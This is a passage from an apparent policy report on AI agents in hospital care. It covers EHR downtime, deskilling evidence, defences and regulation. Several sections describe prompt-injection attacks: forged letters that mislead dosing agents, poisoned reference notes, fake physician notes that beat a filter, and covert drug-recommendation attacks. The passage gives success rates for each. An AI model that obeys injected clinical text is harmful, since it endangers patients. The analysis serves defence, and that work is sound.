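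Stale data is the most dangerous of the four for an individual patient because nobody declares downtime. ONC warns that if staff improperly stop and restart the connection between two systems, data in transit can disappear or become corrupted without warning users. Suppose this happens between the laboratory and the EHR on the morning the gentamicin patient's creatinine rises. The agent finds yesterday's lower value and drafts a dose to match. A doctor checking the results screen might notice that today's result is missing, but the draft may give only the number.

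The guide recommends telling users when a connection fails, for example with an alert on the login page, but an agent that reads the chart through a connector never sees that page. The same problem arises if a hospital points its agent at the read-only copy during a downtime, because the copy stops updating when the EHR fails. After a day on paper, the agent would be working from a chart missing that day's doses and results.

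In the fourth failure, the hospital chooses when to disconnect the agent, usually before it knows whether an attack has taken place. Disconnecting it needlessly gives staff a hard day, but if the hospital waits and the suspicion was right, the agent goes on producing drafts that someone will have to review later. At the 500,000 drug orders a year assumed earlier, that is about 1,370 drafts for each day of delay. Managers who doubt that their wards can cope without the agent will be slower to disconnect it, so a good fallback also helps limit the damage from an attack.

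An agent with its own account is easy to cut off. If an agent instead works under doctors' logins, the hospital may have to suspend those logins, which would also lock the doctors out of the EHR.

### What the CrowdStrike outage did to connections

The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 caused the first of these failures at many hospitals, and its effects on outside connections show how an agent might lose access to a chart that staff can still open. Tully and colleagues studied only hospitals that use Epic, checking from outside about every three hours whether each hospital's internet services were responding. They also tested the web addresses through which other software can request chart data in a standard format called FHIR. An agent from another company might use this kind of connection.

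On the day of the update, those addresses stopped responding at 52 health organisations, which run 299 hospitals. The researchers counted 128 such failures that day, compared with an average of six a day in the two weeks before. The median failure lasted 5.1 hours. At 206 of the 299 hospitals this was the only disruption they detected, so an agent could have lost access to the chart while the hospital's other visible services kept working. The method cannot show whether staff there could still open the EHR.

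Among the services they timed by the other method, about 58% came back within six hours and about 8% took more than 48. Recovery was slow partly because a technician had to repair each crashed computer in person. The affected services included fetal monitoring, access to scans, email and staff schedules. Downtime plans rely on calling in extra staff, but some hospitals had lost the software that shows who is available.

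### How long hospitals could manage

Most CrowdStrike disruptions ended within a day, but those from cyberattacks last much longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike incident, reports that hospitals forced into downtime procedures by a successful attack use them for more than 24 days on average. Few hospitals seem ready to do so for even a tenth of that time.

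In a 2026 Black Book Research survey of 284 people who buy cybersecurity for European hospitals, 59% were confident that their hospital could operate safely for 24 hours without its core health records. The share fell to 32% for 48 hours and 14% for 72, according to ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care*. These figures measure the opinions of people who see the technical weaknesses every day but may know less about how nurses improvise, and who have a reason to stress the danger when they ask for a budget.

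The survey's answers about practice are more informative because they concern facts. Only a quarter of respondents said their hospital had run a full clinical downtime simulation in the past 12 months. Another 32% said their hospital had never run one or had only talked through a scenario around a table, or that they did not know when the last exercise took place. ONC recommends an unannounced drill at least once a year. In *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, ranks being unprepared for a sudden loss of electronic systems second for 2026.

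Planned maintenance gives staff little practice at working without the systems. *Strategy for scheduled downtime of hospital information system utilizing third-party applications* describes a hospital with 1,936 inpatients that shut down its information system from 2:00 to 3:30 in the morning and let staff order through an emergency program. Staff placed 22 orders, which took an average of less than 19 minutes each to carry out. An attack would come without notice, and on a weekday morning there would be far more orders.

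### Whether reliance on AI erodes skill

Drills rely on staff still knowing how to do the work. The fear that AI erodes clinicians' skills rests largely on one study of colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer (Budzyń et al., *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). Four centres in Poland had introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen, but doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after, all by 19 experienced doctors.

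The share of these examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). One explanation is that the doctors had grown used to the software's prompts and searched less carefully without them.

The study had no control group, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The doctors were busier in the later period because they also did 734 examinations with the software, bringing the total to nearly twice the earlier number. Tired doctors could miss more adenomas even if they had never used the software. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the result as a reason for further research and concludes that it does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a comment on the same technology, also recommends a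 cautious reading.

A later trial in Norway did not find the effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

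| Doctors | Before the software | With it | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with the software. After its removal, neither group differed significantly from its starting rate. But the result for the experienced doctors is compatible with a true fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study gives little information about them individually. The study weakens the case for a large and general loss of skill without ruling one out. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that trainees who learned with such software did better later, but they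 studied only six doctors.

These results do not carry over easily to reading charts and ordering drugs. In colonoscopy the software helps spot polyps, but the doctor still does the whole examination. An agent that searches the chart and drafts the order takes over most of the task, so doctors get less practice and could lose more skill. However, looking up a creatinine result does not depend on split-second attention, so a month without practice might reduce doctors' speed more than their accuracy. Of the nine main studies in *Augmentation or erosion?*, only the Polish colonoscopy study measured skill after a period of AI use. The effect on chart review and ordering is unknown.

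There is better evidence that hospitals suffer when staff never learned a skill. During the 2016 ransomware attack, nurses had no formal downtime training and turned to senior colleagues who had worked before the EHR. *Continuing Patient Care during Electronic Health Record Downtime* reports that those colleagues became overloaded because they had to help the younger nurses as well as look after their own patients. Dr. Jayne, a physician who writes a column on health technology, expects that clinicians who have never seen paper charts will soon outnumber those who have. Agents could similarly produce doctors who can use an EHR but have never reviewed a 300-page chart without a summary.

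### The hours that return to staff

Even staff who have kept all their skills need time to do the agent's work. How much time they have depends on how the hospital used the hours the agent saved. If doctors used them to go home on time or talk longer with patients, they can take the work back for a while. If the hospital used them to treat more patients or employ fewer people, staff have no spare time for it.

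Take a hospital of the second kind whose wards need 1,000 hours of clinical work a day while its agents are running. Let *A* be the hours of work that the agents do in place of staff, *P* the extra hours that paper takes at normal patient numbers, and *v* the share by which patient numbers fall. Then

hours needed per day = (1,000 + *A* + *P*) × (1 − *v*)

In the example, *v* is 20% for the first week of an attack and zero by the third, in line with the ransomware studies. The other inputs are invented, including *P*, which is 150 hours. Working on paper clearly takes extra time. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* reports a substantial increase in workload, although the effect on crowding varied.

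| Situation | Agents did no work (*A* = 0) | Agents did 50 hours | Agents did 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agents stop | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,200 |
| First week of an attack, on paper, 20% fewer patients | 920 | 960 | 1,080 |
| Third week, still on paper, normal patient numbers | 1,150 | 1,200 | 1,350 |

In the first week of an attack, the drop in patients frees enough staff time to cover the added paperwork and, if the hospital used agents lightly, the work they did. The hospital runs short of staff once *A* and *P* together exceed 250 hours. By the third week, patients have returned and every column shows a staff shortage, with the heaviest user of agents needing 35% more hours than it has. That row may overstate the shortage, because the average recovery in patient numbers includes hospitals whose systems were back by then, and a hospital still on paper may keep turning patients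 away. When only the agents stop, patient numbers do not fall, so an outage at the agents' provider could strain a hospital that uses agents heavily more than the first week of an attack would.

For now, most hospitals are near the first column. ECU Health's chart summaries save a total of roughly three hours a day across nine hospitals, so losing them would be a nuisance. The right-hand column describes hospitals that give agents a much larger share of the work, and many hospitals might reach it gradually without anyone deciding to depend on agents.

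The totals also hide bottlenecks, because freed hours are often in the wrong department. Surgeons whose operations are cancelled can carry blood samples, but they can't replace pharmacists, and AMC PSO notes that licensing rules limit the use of outside staff in the pharmacy. Years of automation can make a bottleneck severe. The laboratory at the hospital attacked in 2016 could process about 6,000 tests an hour, of which only 15% needed a person. When the laboratory works on paper, every test needs a person, so even with 20% fewer tests, the manual work would be more than five times the normal amount. Doctors there kept ordering the full range of tests because they did not know this.

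### Recovery and re-entry

Returning to normal after an outage adds work at first. AMC PSO estimates that the pharmacy and laboratory may need two to three staff hours of recovery for every hour of downtime, which would be roughly 1,150 to 1,730 hours for a 24-day outage. It also warns that problems compound as an outage runs over several shifts. It suggests restoring the pharmacy and laboratory systems before electronic ordering, and checking the medication record and laboratory values before clinicians see them.

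Staff must also decide what to type in, what to scan and what to leave on paper. ONC advises entering information such as orders as coded data, and scanning documents whose contents won't otherwise be entered. A short-staffed hospital will be tempted to scan nearly everything, and an agent that can read scans makes this look safer than it is. The agent might find a penicillin allergy that a nurse wrote on a downtime form, but the EHR's own allergy warning would not appear if the form was only scanned.

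The restored chart can mislead an agent even if nobody has attacked it. If a nurse gave gentamicin on paper and the dose never reached the EHR, the chart shows a missed dose and the agent may draft an order for another. If a clerk entered an 8 a.m. dose at 5 p.m. and recorded the time of entry, the agent may schedule the next dose too late. A patient who arrived during the outage has a temporary number, and until staff merge it with the old record, the agent may find a chart with no allergies or history. Staff who worked through the outage know to doubt these records, but the agent has no information about the outage unless the hospital puts a warning in its prompt.

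Agents that start work automatically need particular care after an outage. When the laboratory connection restarts, several days of results may arrive within minutes, and each could trigger an agent. The agent might mistake a dangerous potassium value from last Tuesday for a current one and draft an order for urgent treatment that the patient has already had. An agent may also resume an interrupted task using a chart summary that is now weeks out of date, so it is safer to cancel these tasks and start them again.

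Hospitals could also speed up re-entry by having agents read the handwritten forms and draft coded entries. This could save many of the recovery hours. A person could check each draft, but the check has to use the handwritten page. If staff compare the drafts with a summary that the same agent wrote, a misread dose will match in both places.

Under the AMC PSO guidance, clinicians wait until someone has validated the current medication and laboratory data. An agent should wait at least as long, and probably longer, because clinicians can ask the patient what happened during the outage. The wards would then have a working EHR, a backlog of paper and no agent for the first days after the systems return, when the hours in the staffing calculation are hardest to find.

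## Defences that limit what an agent can do

When a hospital starts or restarts an agent, it decides which charts the agent can open, which functions it can use and who checks its work. No model in the published medical experiments has resisted every kind of misleading text, so a hospital has to plan for a forged letter misleading its agent. Most of the defences below therefore work outside the model.

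### Permissions, logins and tool lists

Under least privilege, the agent gets only what it needs to draft the gentamicin order, which is the patient's chart, the drug list and a function that saves a draft. A forged letter then cannot make it open another patient's chart or email anyone, because its account has no permission to do either.

A hospital has to enforce an agent's limits on its own servers. In the medical application that Liam Kearns studied in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, the database restricted what each user could see, but the program built its prompts from copies of the data held in the user's browser. A logged-in user could read or change a copy before it went to the model, so the database's restrictions no longer protected anything in the prompt.

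Least privilege leaves the agent everything that the task does require. The forged letter can still change the dose on this man's order.

Separate logins for agents make the audit log clearer and let a hospital cut off an agent without locking out doctors. Short-lived logins add protection against theft. When the doctor asks for the draft, the EHR could issue the agent a key that works for only one patient and expires after 15 minutes. A stolen key would soon be useless, whereas some of the credentials stolen through LiteLLM still worked nearly five months later. But short-lived keys don't stop prompt injection, which makes the agent misuse its own key while it is valid. Malicious code inside the agent's program could also collect each new key as it arrived.

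With a fixed list of allowed tools, ordinary software checks the name of each tool the model requests and refuses any that is not on the list. The check does not involve a language model, so text in a letter cannot create an exception. The list can also restrict how the agent uses a tool, for example by accepting drafts only for the patient whose chart is open.

The agent can still use a permitted tool to do the wrong thing, such as saving a draft with a dangerous dose. An attacker who controls a supplier's systems could also change what a permitted tool does while keeping its name. Kearns points out that his list would miss this. The remedy, which he did not build, is to store an approved version of each tool's definition and reject any change until someone has reviewed it.

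### Separating reading from acting

Even a short list of tools is dangerous if the same model reads a stranger's letter and then chooses the next step. Some designs split these jobs. *Why Trust Your Agent?* summarises one of them, CaMeL, which takes the sequence of steps from the user's request alone. Text that the agent retrieves later can fill in values but cannot add, remove or reorder steps. CaMeL also labels each value with where it may go, so the software can refuse to put a value from one patient's chart into a message to someone else.

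For the gentamicin patient, the agent would turn the doctor's request into a plan before opening any records: read the allergies, read the blood results, get last year's kidney function from the letter, and draft an order. A model with no tools would read the letter and return only that value. If the letter also contained an instruction to send the chart somewhere, the chart would not be sent, because the plan has no such step and the model reading the letter has no tools to send it.

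On AgentDojo, a set of non-medical test tasks for agents, CaMeL solved most tasks with provable security but lost some usefulness. The proof covers the steps and the movement of data but not whether the values are true, so if the letter falsely gives a normal creatinine, that value goes into the dose calculation as planned.

Hospital staff would notice the lost usefulness. In the original example, the agent looked for the old letter only after it saw the raised creatinine, so a plan fixed in advance might not have included the letter. An agent that never acts on requests in documents also won't draft an order for the repeat blood test that a discharge letter asks for, unless the doctor asks for it too. A hospital could let the agent show such requests to the doctor as suggestions, which keeps the protection but gives the doctor another item to review.

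### Two designs of a medical report generator

Researchers have rarely tested such designs on medical tasks. Kearns did so in May and June 2026 with an application that writes reports on hospital visits, including visits for suspected Covid-19. The patients were invented and the chest X-rays came from a public collection.

In the original design, a single agent had access to every tool and all the data. It also kept one conversation running across requests, so an attack in one user's request could bring up another patient's report.

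The redesign divided the work among four agents. The first chose which of the others to use and received no patient data. The second looked up the patient. The third compared the X-ray with similar ones in a reference library and ran Covid-Net, an image-recognition program that is not a language model. The fourth wrote the report. Each agent could use only the tools on its list and kept no memory between requests. The server built the prompts, and a filter scored each request by how closely it resembled known attacks.

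Kearns ran both designs with five models, three from OpenAI (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano), one from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and one from Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5). Each combination of model and design wrote 40 ordinary reports and 40 Covid-19 reports, 800 in all. He also wrote 20 attack scenarios for each of three routes, which were misleading text in the free-text fields of the visit record, misleading text in the notes attached to reference X-rays, and changes to the data that the user's browser sent to the server. The redesign takes no prompt data from the browser, so he tested the third route only on the original design, where 59% of those attacks succeeded. There were 500 attack trials in total.

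Attacks through poisoned reference notes succeeded in 31% of trials with the original design and 10% with the redesign. For attacks through text in data fields, the rate fell from 42% to 25%. Both drops are larger than chance would explain. No model resisted all three attack routes in the original design. Each model faced 20 attacks per route, which is too few to rank the models.

The two designs also differed in what successful attackers achieved.

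| Aim of the attack | Trials per design | Successes, original | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the diagnosis, through reference notes | 50 | 24 | 10 |
| Change the diagnosis, through data fields | 30 | 23 | 22 |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Use a tool that the task did not need | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report with other content | 25 | 10 | 0 |

Seven of the nine disclosures in the original design exposed patient records, compared with none of the three in the redesign. The models were about as easy to mislead as before. In six of the seven tool attacks that the redesign stopped, the model still requested the forbidden tool, but the list in the surrounding software blocked the request.

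Of the 35 attacks that still worked, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 diagnosis or its probability. The access limits could not stop these because the agent's job was to write a diagnosis in a report, and it needed no extra access to write a different one. Permission to report "Covid-19 positive" also allows the agent to report "Covid-19 negative", and the application could not work without that permission. The same is true of an agent that drafts orders, since any account that can save the right gentamicin dose can also save a wrong one.

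The most persistent attacks imitated clinical authority. Two scenarios written as a physician's notes succeeded against every model in both designs, and the filter let both through. The filter rejected only two of the 20 data-field scenarios, both crude commands to the model. Kearns had not applied it to the reference notes.

The redesign did reduce diagnosis attacks through the reference notes, from 24 of 50 to 10. Kearns suggests this was because the report-writing agent received the notes only through the X-ray agent's structured output, while it received the data fields directly, as text it was meant to use. If so, the result supports separating reading from acting, but he did not record what each agent did with the notes.

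Report accuracy rose from 72.5% to 86.5% with the redesign, and every model improved on both kinds of report. A report counted as accurate if the agent used the right tools, filled in every required field, invented nothing and gave the Covid-19 results correctly. Dividing the work into smaller tasks may have helped. Fewer failed runs also contributed, since runs that ended in an error before producing a report counted as inaccurate, and these fell from 24 to seven. Even without an attack, 54 of the redesign's 400 reports were wrong or missing.

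Several features of the study limit what a hospital can conclude from it. All five models were small and cheap, and stronger ones may behave differently. Kearns tested one application, wrote the attacks and the filter himself, and scored the results alone, knowing which design had produced them. He ran each attack once per model and design, and grouped the attacks by aim only after seeing the results. He did not test attackers who adapt to the defences. The original design built prompts from the browser's data, an unusually serious flaw, so the redesign would probably have helped a better-built application less. The study also cannot separate the effects of the individual controls. Of the 43 previously successful attacks that the redesign stopped, the filter accounts for at most six and the tool list for another six. The other 31 could be due to any of the remaining changes.

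These limits affect the finding about diagnoses least, because it follows from the agent's purpose. Kearns proposes a check that does not depend on the language model. In his redesign, the Covid-Net result passed through the report-writing agent, which could alter it. The application could instead write that result into the report after the model has finished, overriding whatever the model wrote, then compare the model's summary with it and flag any disagreement. He did not test this proposal.

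Hospitals could do the same with drug doses. Ordinary software would take the creatinine directly from the laboratory system, calculate the highest safe gentamicin dose and compare it with the agent's draft, so the forged letter would not affect the calculation. This works only where a trusted number and an agreed formula exist, and most of what is in a referral letter, such as the reason a specialist stopped a drug, has neither. It also fails if someone has altered the laboratory value.

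### Checking judgements against the patient's findings

Sakib and colleagues addressed the harder case, where the misleading text is an opinion. In their October 2026 experiments, adding agents did not reliably help, because text in the shared record reaches every agent at once. They therefore built a defence that checks the record's contents.

One defence uses a distinction that doctors already make in their notes, between findings (symptoms, examination results and test results) and judgements (conclusions drawn from findings, such as a diagnosis or a recommendation). After the system gives its answer, a small model labels each sentence of the record as a finding or a judgement. A second model checks whether any judgement supports the answer. If none does, the answer stands. Otherwise, a third step tests each judgement against the findings and general medical knowledge. The software deletes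 the judgements that fail, and the system answers again from the remaining record.

In one example, a newborn has been exposed to HIV and the mother has a detectable level of virus. The agents recommend zidovudine, a drug that helps prevent infection. After someone inserts a note claiming that experts agree on reassurance alone, the agents recommend that instead. The defence removes the note because the mother's viral level does not support it, and the agents recommend zidovudine again.

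Sakib and colleagues compared attack success rates with and without their defence. The strongest existing defence they tested was PromptArmor, which looks for inserted text and removes it.

| System and model | No defence | PromptArmor | Checking judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, Qwen | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents, Qwen | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents, Qwen | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
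| Single model, Llama | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents, Llama | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

MDAgents and MedAgents are two published designs for groups of medical agents. The defence changed their accuracy on questions without an attack by no more than 0.4 percentage points. On a second set of questions with misleading context, it lowered the attack success rate for MDAgents with Qwen from between 25% and 36% to about 5%. It was less effective when the systems wrote free-text advice after reading the poisoned documents from *MPIB*. In that test, the share of harmful answers from MDAgents fell from 26.5% to 14.1% with Qwen and from 33.3% to 19.9% with Llama.

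The same model, Qwen3.8-27B, often served as both the system under attack and the checker. Its checks could still be independent because it judged the suspect sentence against findings that did not include that sentence. When the researchers removed the labelling step, so that the checker received the whole record, attacks using a note that claimed expert agreement succeeded in 33 to 40% of cases instead of 10%. For a hospital, this suggests that keeping suspect text out of the checker's evidence matters more than buying the checker from another company.

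Determined attackers still get through fairly often. Three attacks designed with knowledge of the defence succeeded in 3 to 14% of 100 test cases, compared with 19 to 52% without the defence. An attacker who could see each answer and rewrite the text up to five times succeeded in 27 to 35%, compared with 54 to 84% without the defence. This attack is more realistic for someone using a patient chatbot than for a stranger sending a fax, who normally doesn't see how the agent responds.

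The defence also accepts every finding as true. If the forged letter in the gentamicin patient's chart gives the opinion that his kidneys are healthy, the checker can compare it with his raised creatinine and reject it. If the letter reports a normal creatinine from last week, the checker treats the forged value as evidence. Sakib and colleagues exclude such cases and say that hospitals have to verify these values at their source.

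### Reading a model's internal signals

In November 2026, Hauke and colleagues tested whether signals inside a model reveal an attack that is not apparent from its answer. They used a published tool to turn these signals into plain-language descriptions. A second model, which saw neither the patient's record nor the attack, then checked the descriptions and the answers separately for signs of manipulation.

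In tests on discharge letters altered to make Gemma-3-27B omit illnesses, the second model detected 49 of 50 attacks from the descriptions and two from the answers. When the same attack was delivered another way, it detected 45 from the descriptions and one from the answers. It falsely flagged at most two in 50 clean letters. However, one version of an attack that made Gemma recommend a particular drug without revealing why worked in all 50 cases, and the second model caught only seven from the descriptions and none from the answers. These samples are small, and nobody has yet tested attacks built to evade the method. The method also needs extra computation for every word or part of a word in the answer, and access to the model's internal signals, which companies that sell closed models do not normally give to hospitals.

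### What the defences cost

Some of these controls take little computation to run, but they take work to maintain. A tool list adds a comparison of names, and a short-lived key adds a request to the server. However, a hospital that builds 50 agents has to write 50 lists and keep them up to date, and a nurse who finds an agent blocked from something it needs will ask for a wider list. After a few years of such requests, an agent may have nearly the access that its list was meant to block.

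Dividing work among agents takes longer. In Kearns' study, the redesign added between 5 and 72 seconds to the typical report, depending on the model and the type of report. This delay makes no difference for a discharge summary prepared overnight, but an emergency doctor waiting for a chart summary would notice 72 seconds and might stop using the tool. Even the most expensive reports cost less than 18 cents, and for four of the five models the cost rose by at most 20%.

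Sakib and colleagues estimate that their check uses about 8,000 tokens per record, which costs roughly $2 per 1,000 records. A hospital would pay more, because a real chart could be many times longer than their exam questions and the labelling model reads it one sentence at a time.

The check's bigger drawback is that it discards useful advice. The researchers measured this by adding true notes that argued for the correct answer. On one set of exam questions, MDAgents with Qwen answered 89% correctly without a note and 98% with one. With a note and the defence on, it answered 93% correctly, keeping less than half of the gain. On the hardest questions, the corresponding figures were 37%, 83% and 52%.

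This loss is greatest in the cases where a hospital most needs the judgement. The checker keeps only the judgements it can confirm, and it can confirm the fewest in the cases the model finds hardest, which are often the ones a family doctor asks a specialist about. A specialist's letter about a rare disease may recommend something that the findings alone would not suggest, and the defence would tend to delete that recommendation before the agent reads it. Sakib and colleagues suggest giving the checker access to trusted medical sources. Another option is to show the doctor the deleted sentences, though a doctor who sees many harmless deletions will stop looking at them.

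Approvals take clinicians' time, and the total depends on which steps require them. The hospital that drafts 500,000 drug orders a year drafts about 1,370 a day. The agent in the gentamicin example made four tool requests. If every order involved four requests and each approval took 20 seconds, approving them all would take about 30 hours of staff time a day. Approving only the final drafts, which doctors already have to do, would take under eight. Requiring a second person's approval for the most dangerous 5% of drafts would add about 23 minutes a day. The 20 seconds is an invented figure, and properly checking a kidney dose against the original results would take longer.

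Requiring clinicians to approve every step would probably also be less safe. Most steps are harmless look-ups, and clinicians who approve thousands of them will stop reading them, as they already do with most drug warnings. Approvals are better saved for steps that staff cannot easily undo, such as sending a message outside the hospital, giving a drug or changing an allergy in the coded fields. Tool lists and narrow permissions can limit the other steps without anyone having to review them.

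### The HIPAA Security Rule in December 2026

Few of these controls are compulsory. In the United States, the main requirements for hospital computer security come from the Security Rule under HIPAA, a 1996 law on health insurance and health information. The government issued the rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013.

In January 2025 the US health department proposed a major update in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). It argued that cyberattacks had escalated, that care now depends on computers at almost every stage, and that compliance with the existing rule was inconsistent. The update would remove the distinction between "required" and "addressable" measures, with limited exceptions, so a hospital could no longer document its way out of testing its emergency plan. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA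 Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, list the other main duties:

- encryption and a second proof of identity at login
- an inventory of technology and a map of the network
- a test attack on the systems every year and a scan for weaknesses every six months
- written confirmation from suppliers every year that they have certain protections in place
- a review of risks and an audit of compliance every year

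The government has not adopted the update. In July 2026 it moved the expected date for a final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the work as a long-term action. Such dates are nonbinding estimates, and hospitals must follow the existing rule in the meantime, according to Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reads the new date as a sign that the department still intends to finalize the rule in some form.

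Cost and vague wording are both obstacles to updating the HIPAA Security Rule. The department estimated that the update would cost about $9.3 billion in its first year, according to the National Law Review, and received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The trade association for EHR vendors objects that parts of the proposal refer to "prevailing cryptographic standards" and similar authorities without naming any, which would leave hospitals guessing how to comply (EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026)). It wants the department to name existing federal guidance or publish a new proposal, and a new proposal would delay the rule further. However, the Change Healthcare attack has renewed pressure for an update, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026).

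The department finished updating HIPAA's Privacy Rule, which governs how organisations use and share health information, in November 2026. That update took almost six years from proposal to final rule (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). At the same pace, the Security Rule update would arrive at the end of 2030.

Even if the department adopts the proposal unchanged, it will improve ordinary security more than the security of agents. A second proof of identity could have hindered the attackers who entered Change Healthcare with stolen login details, but it would not stop a forged letter, because the agent reading the letter has already logged in. The inventory would be useful, because the department expects it to include AI software (Healthcare Law Insights, 2025), and a hospital would have to look for tools that staff had installed without approval. The yearly test attack could include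 misleading documents, but none of the listed duties requires this.

The rule in force applies to agents in general terms. It requires hospitals to limit electronic access to the people and software programs that have access rights, to identify each user uniquely and to record activity in their systems. A hospital that runs an agent under a doctor's login would struggle to meet the last two requirements. The rule does not mention tool lists or separating reading from acting.

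### The FDA and clinical software

The FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices, can regulate software only if it counts as a device. Congress has excluded several kinds of software from that category, including electronic patient record software, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Covington (2026) lists four criteria that software advising clinicians must meet to be exempt as well. It must not analyse medical images, signals or patterns. It must display or analyse medical information, and it must give its recommendations to health professionals. Those professionals must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently.

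An agent that suggests a gentamicin dose and shows its sources might meet all four criteria. An agent that reads the patient's X-ray would fail the first, and one that places the order itself goes beyond making a recommendation. The fourth criterion gives little protection against a forged letter, because the source the doctor opens to review is the forgery itself.

In January 2026 the FDA loosened its interpretation. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), the agency will generally not apply the device rules to software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is "clinically appropriate", a term it has not defined. It also removed two considerations that could count against the exemption, automation bias and whether the clinician has to decide quickly, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* explains. Under the old text, a company had a regulatory reason to consider whether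 hurried doctors would accept the software's answer without checking it. The trials in which physicians gave up right answers for wrong advice suggest that this concern was reasonable.

The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices on 18 August 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a framework that rates software by how independently it acts and by the consequences of a wrong output. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a summary by a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, an agent that starts treatment for a stroke on its own would rank above one that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection. A program that only gives information can also rank high if an error could do serious harm, such as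 one that advises someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department. The company that makes the device would have to evaluate the finished product, whatever the supplier of the underlying model had shown about that model.

Several of the paper's suggestions match the defences above. Innolitics lists ten abilities that makers could have to test, including staying within the intended task under prompt injection, adjusting doses for poor kidney function, and waiting for a person's approval before an irreversible action. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests would also fail, a sensible addition given the *MPIB* results. The FDA also asks how makers should detect and respond to a supplier's changes to its model.

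The paper is not binding or even draft guidance, and some of its ideas for monitoring devices after sale may need new legal authority, according to Lenz (2026) in *Regulating a Moving Target*. The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter (2026), *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*) and plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year (Taylor (2026), *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). So far it has only asked whether agents need additional oversight because they take several steps alone, use outside tools and leave fewer chances for human review, according to another note by Arnold & Porter (2026).

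| Control | Required of US hospitals now | Proposed or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Access only for people and programs with access rights | No specific rule for agents |
| Separate login for the agent | A unique identity for each user, without mention of agents | A second proof of identity at login |
| Short-lived keys | No | No |
| Reading separated from acting | No | No |
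| Fixed list of tools | No | No, though the FDA asks whether tool use needs more oversight |
| Independent check of outputs | No | FDA paper: tests of dosing and resistance to prompt injection |
| Approval before irreversible actions | No general federal rule for agents | FDA paper: one of the abilities to test |
| Record of what the agent did | Yes, in general terms | A yearly audit of compliance |

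### The European Union and England

In the European Union, software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. Most software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions needs a review by an outside body before sale, and its maker must address protection against unauthorised access. The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI in devices that need such a review. Makers must build in automatic logs and human oversight that takes automation bias into account. They must also protect the system against manipulated inputs and poisoned training data, a requirement that matches the attacks described here more closely than any in the US. But under the Act as passed, these duties apply to medical devices from August 2027 at the earliest, so no hospital could rely on them in December 2026.

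England's health service treats the problem as a clinical risk. The safety standard DCB0129 applies to makers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it. Each organisation has to name a clinician responsible for safety, keep a log of hazards and explain in writing how it has reduced them. Hospitals also assess their data security every year. A hospital that follows DCB0160 properly should record a misleading referral letter as a hazard of its agent, but the standard leaves the hospital to decide whether a tool list, an independent dose check or a doctor's signature is enough. British regulators may later be more specific about the software itself. In October 2026, officials from the FDA and the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and devices, were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined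 frameworks for regulating genAI*.
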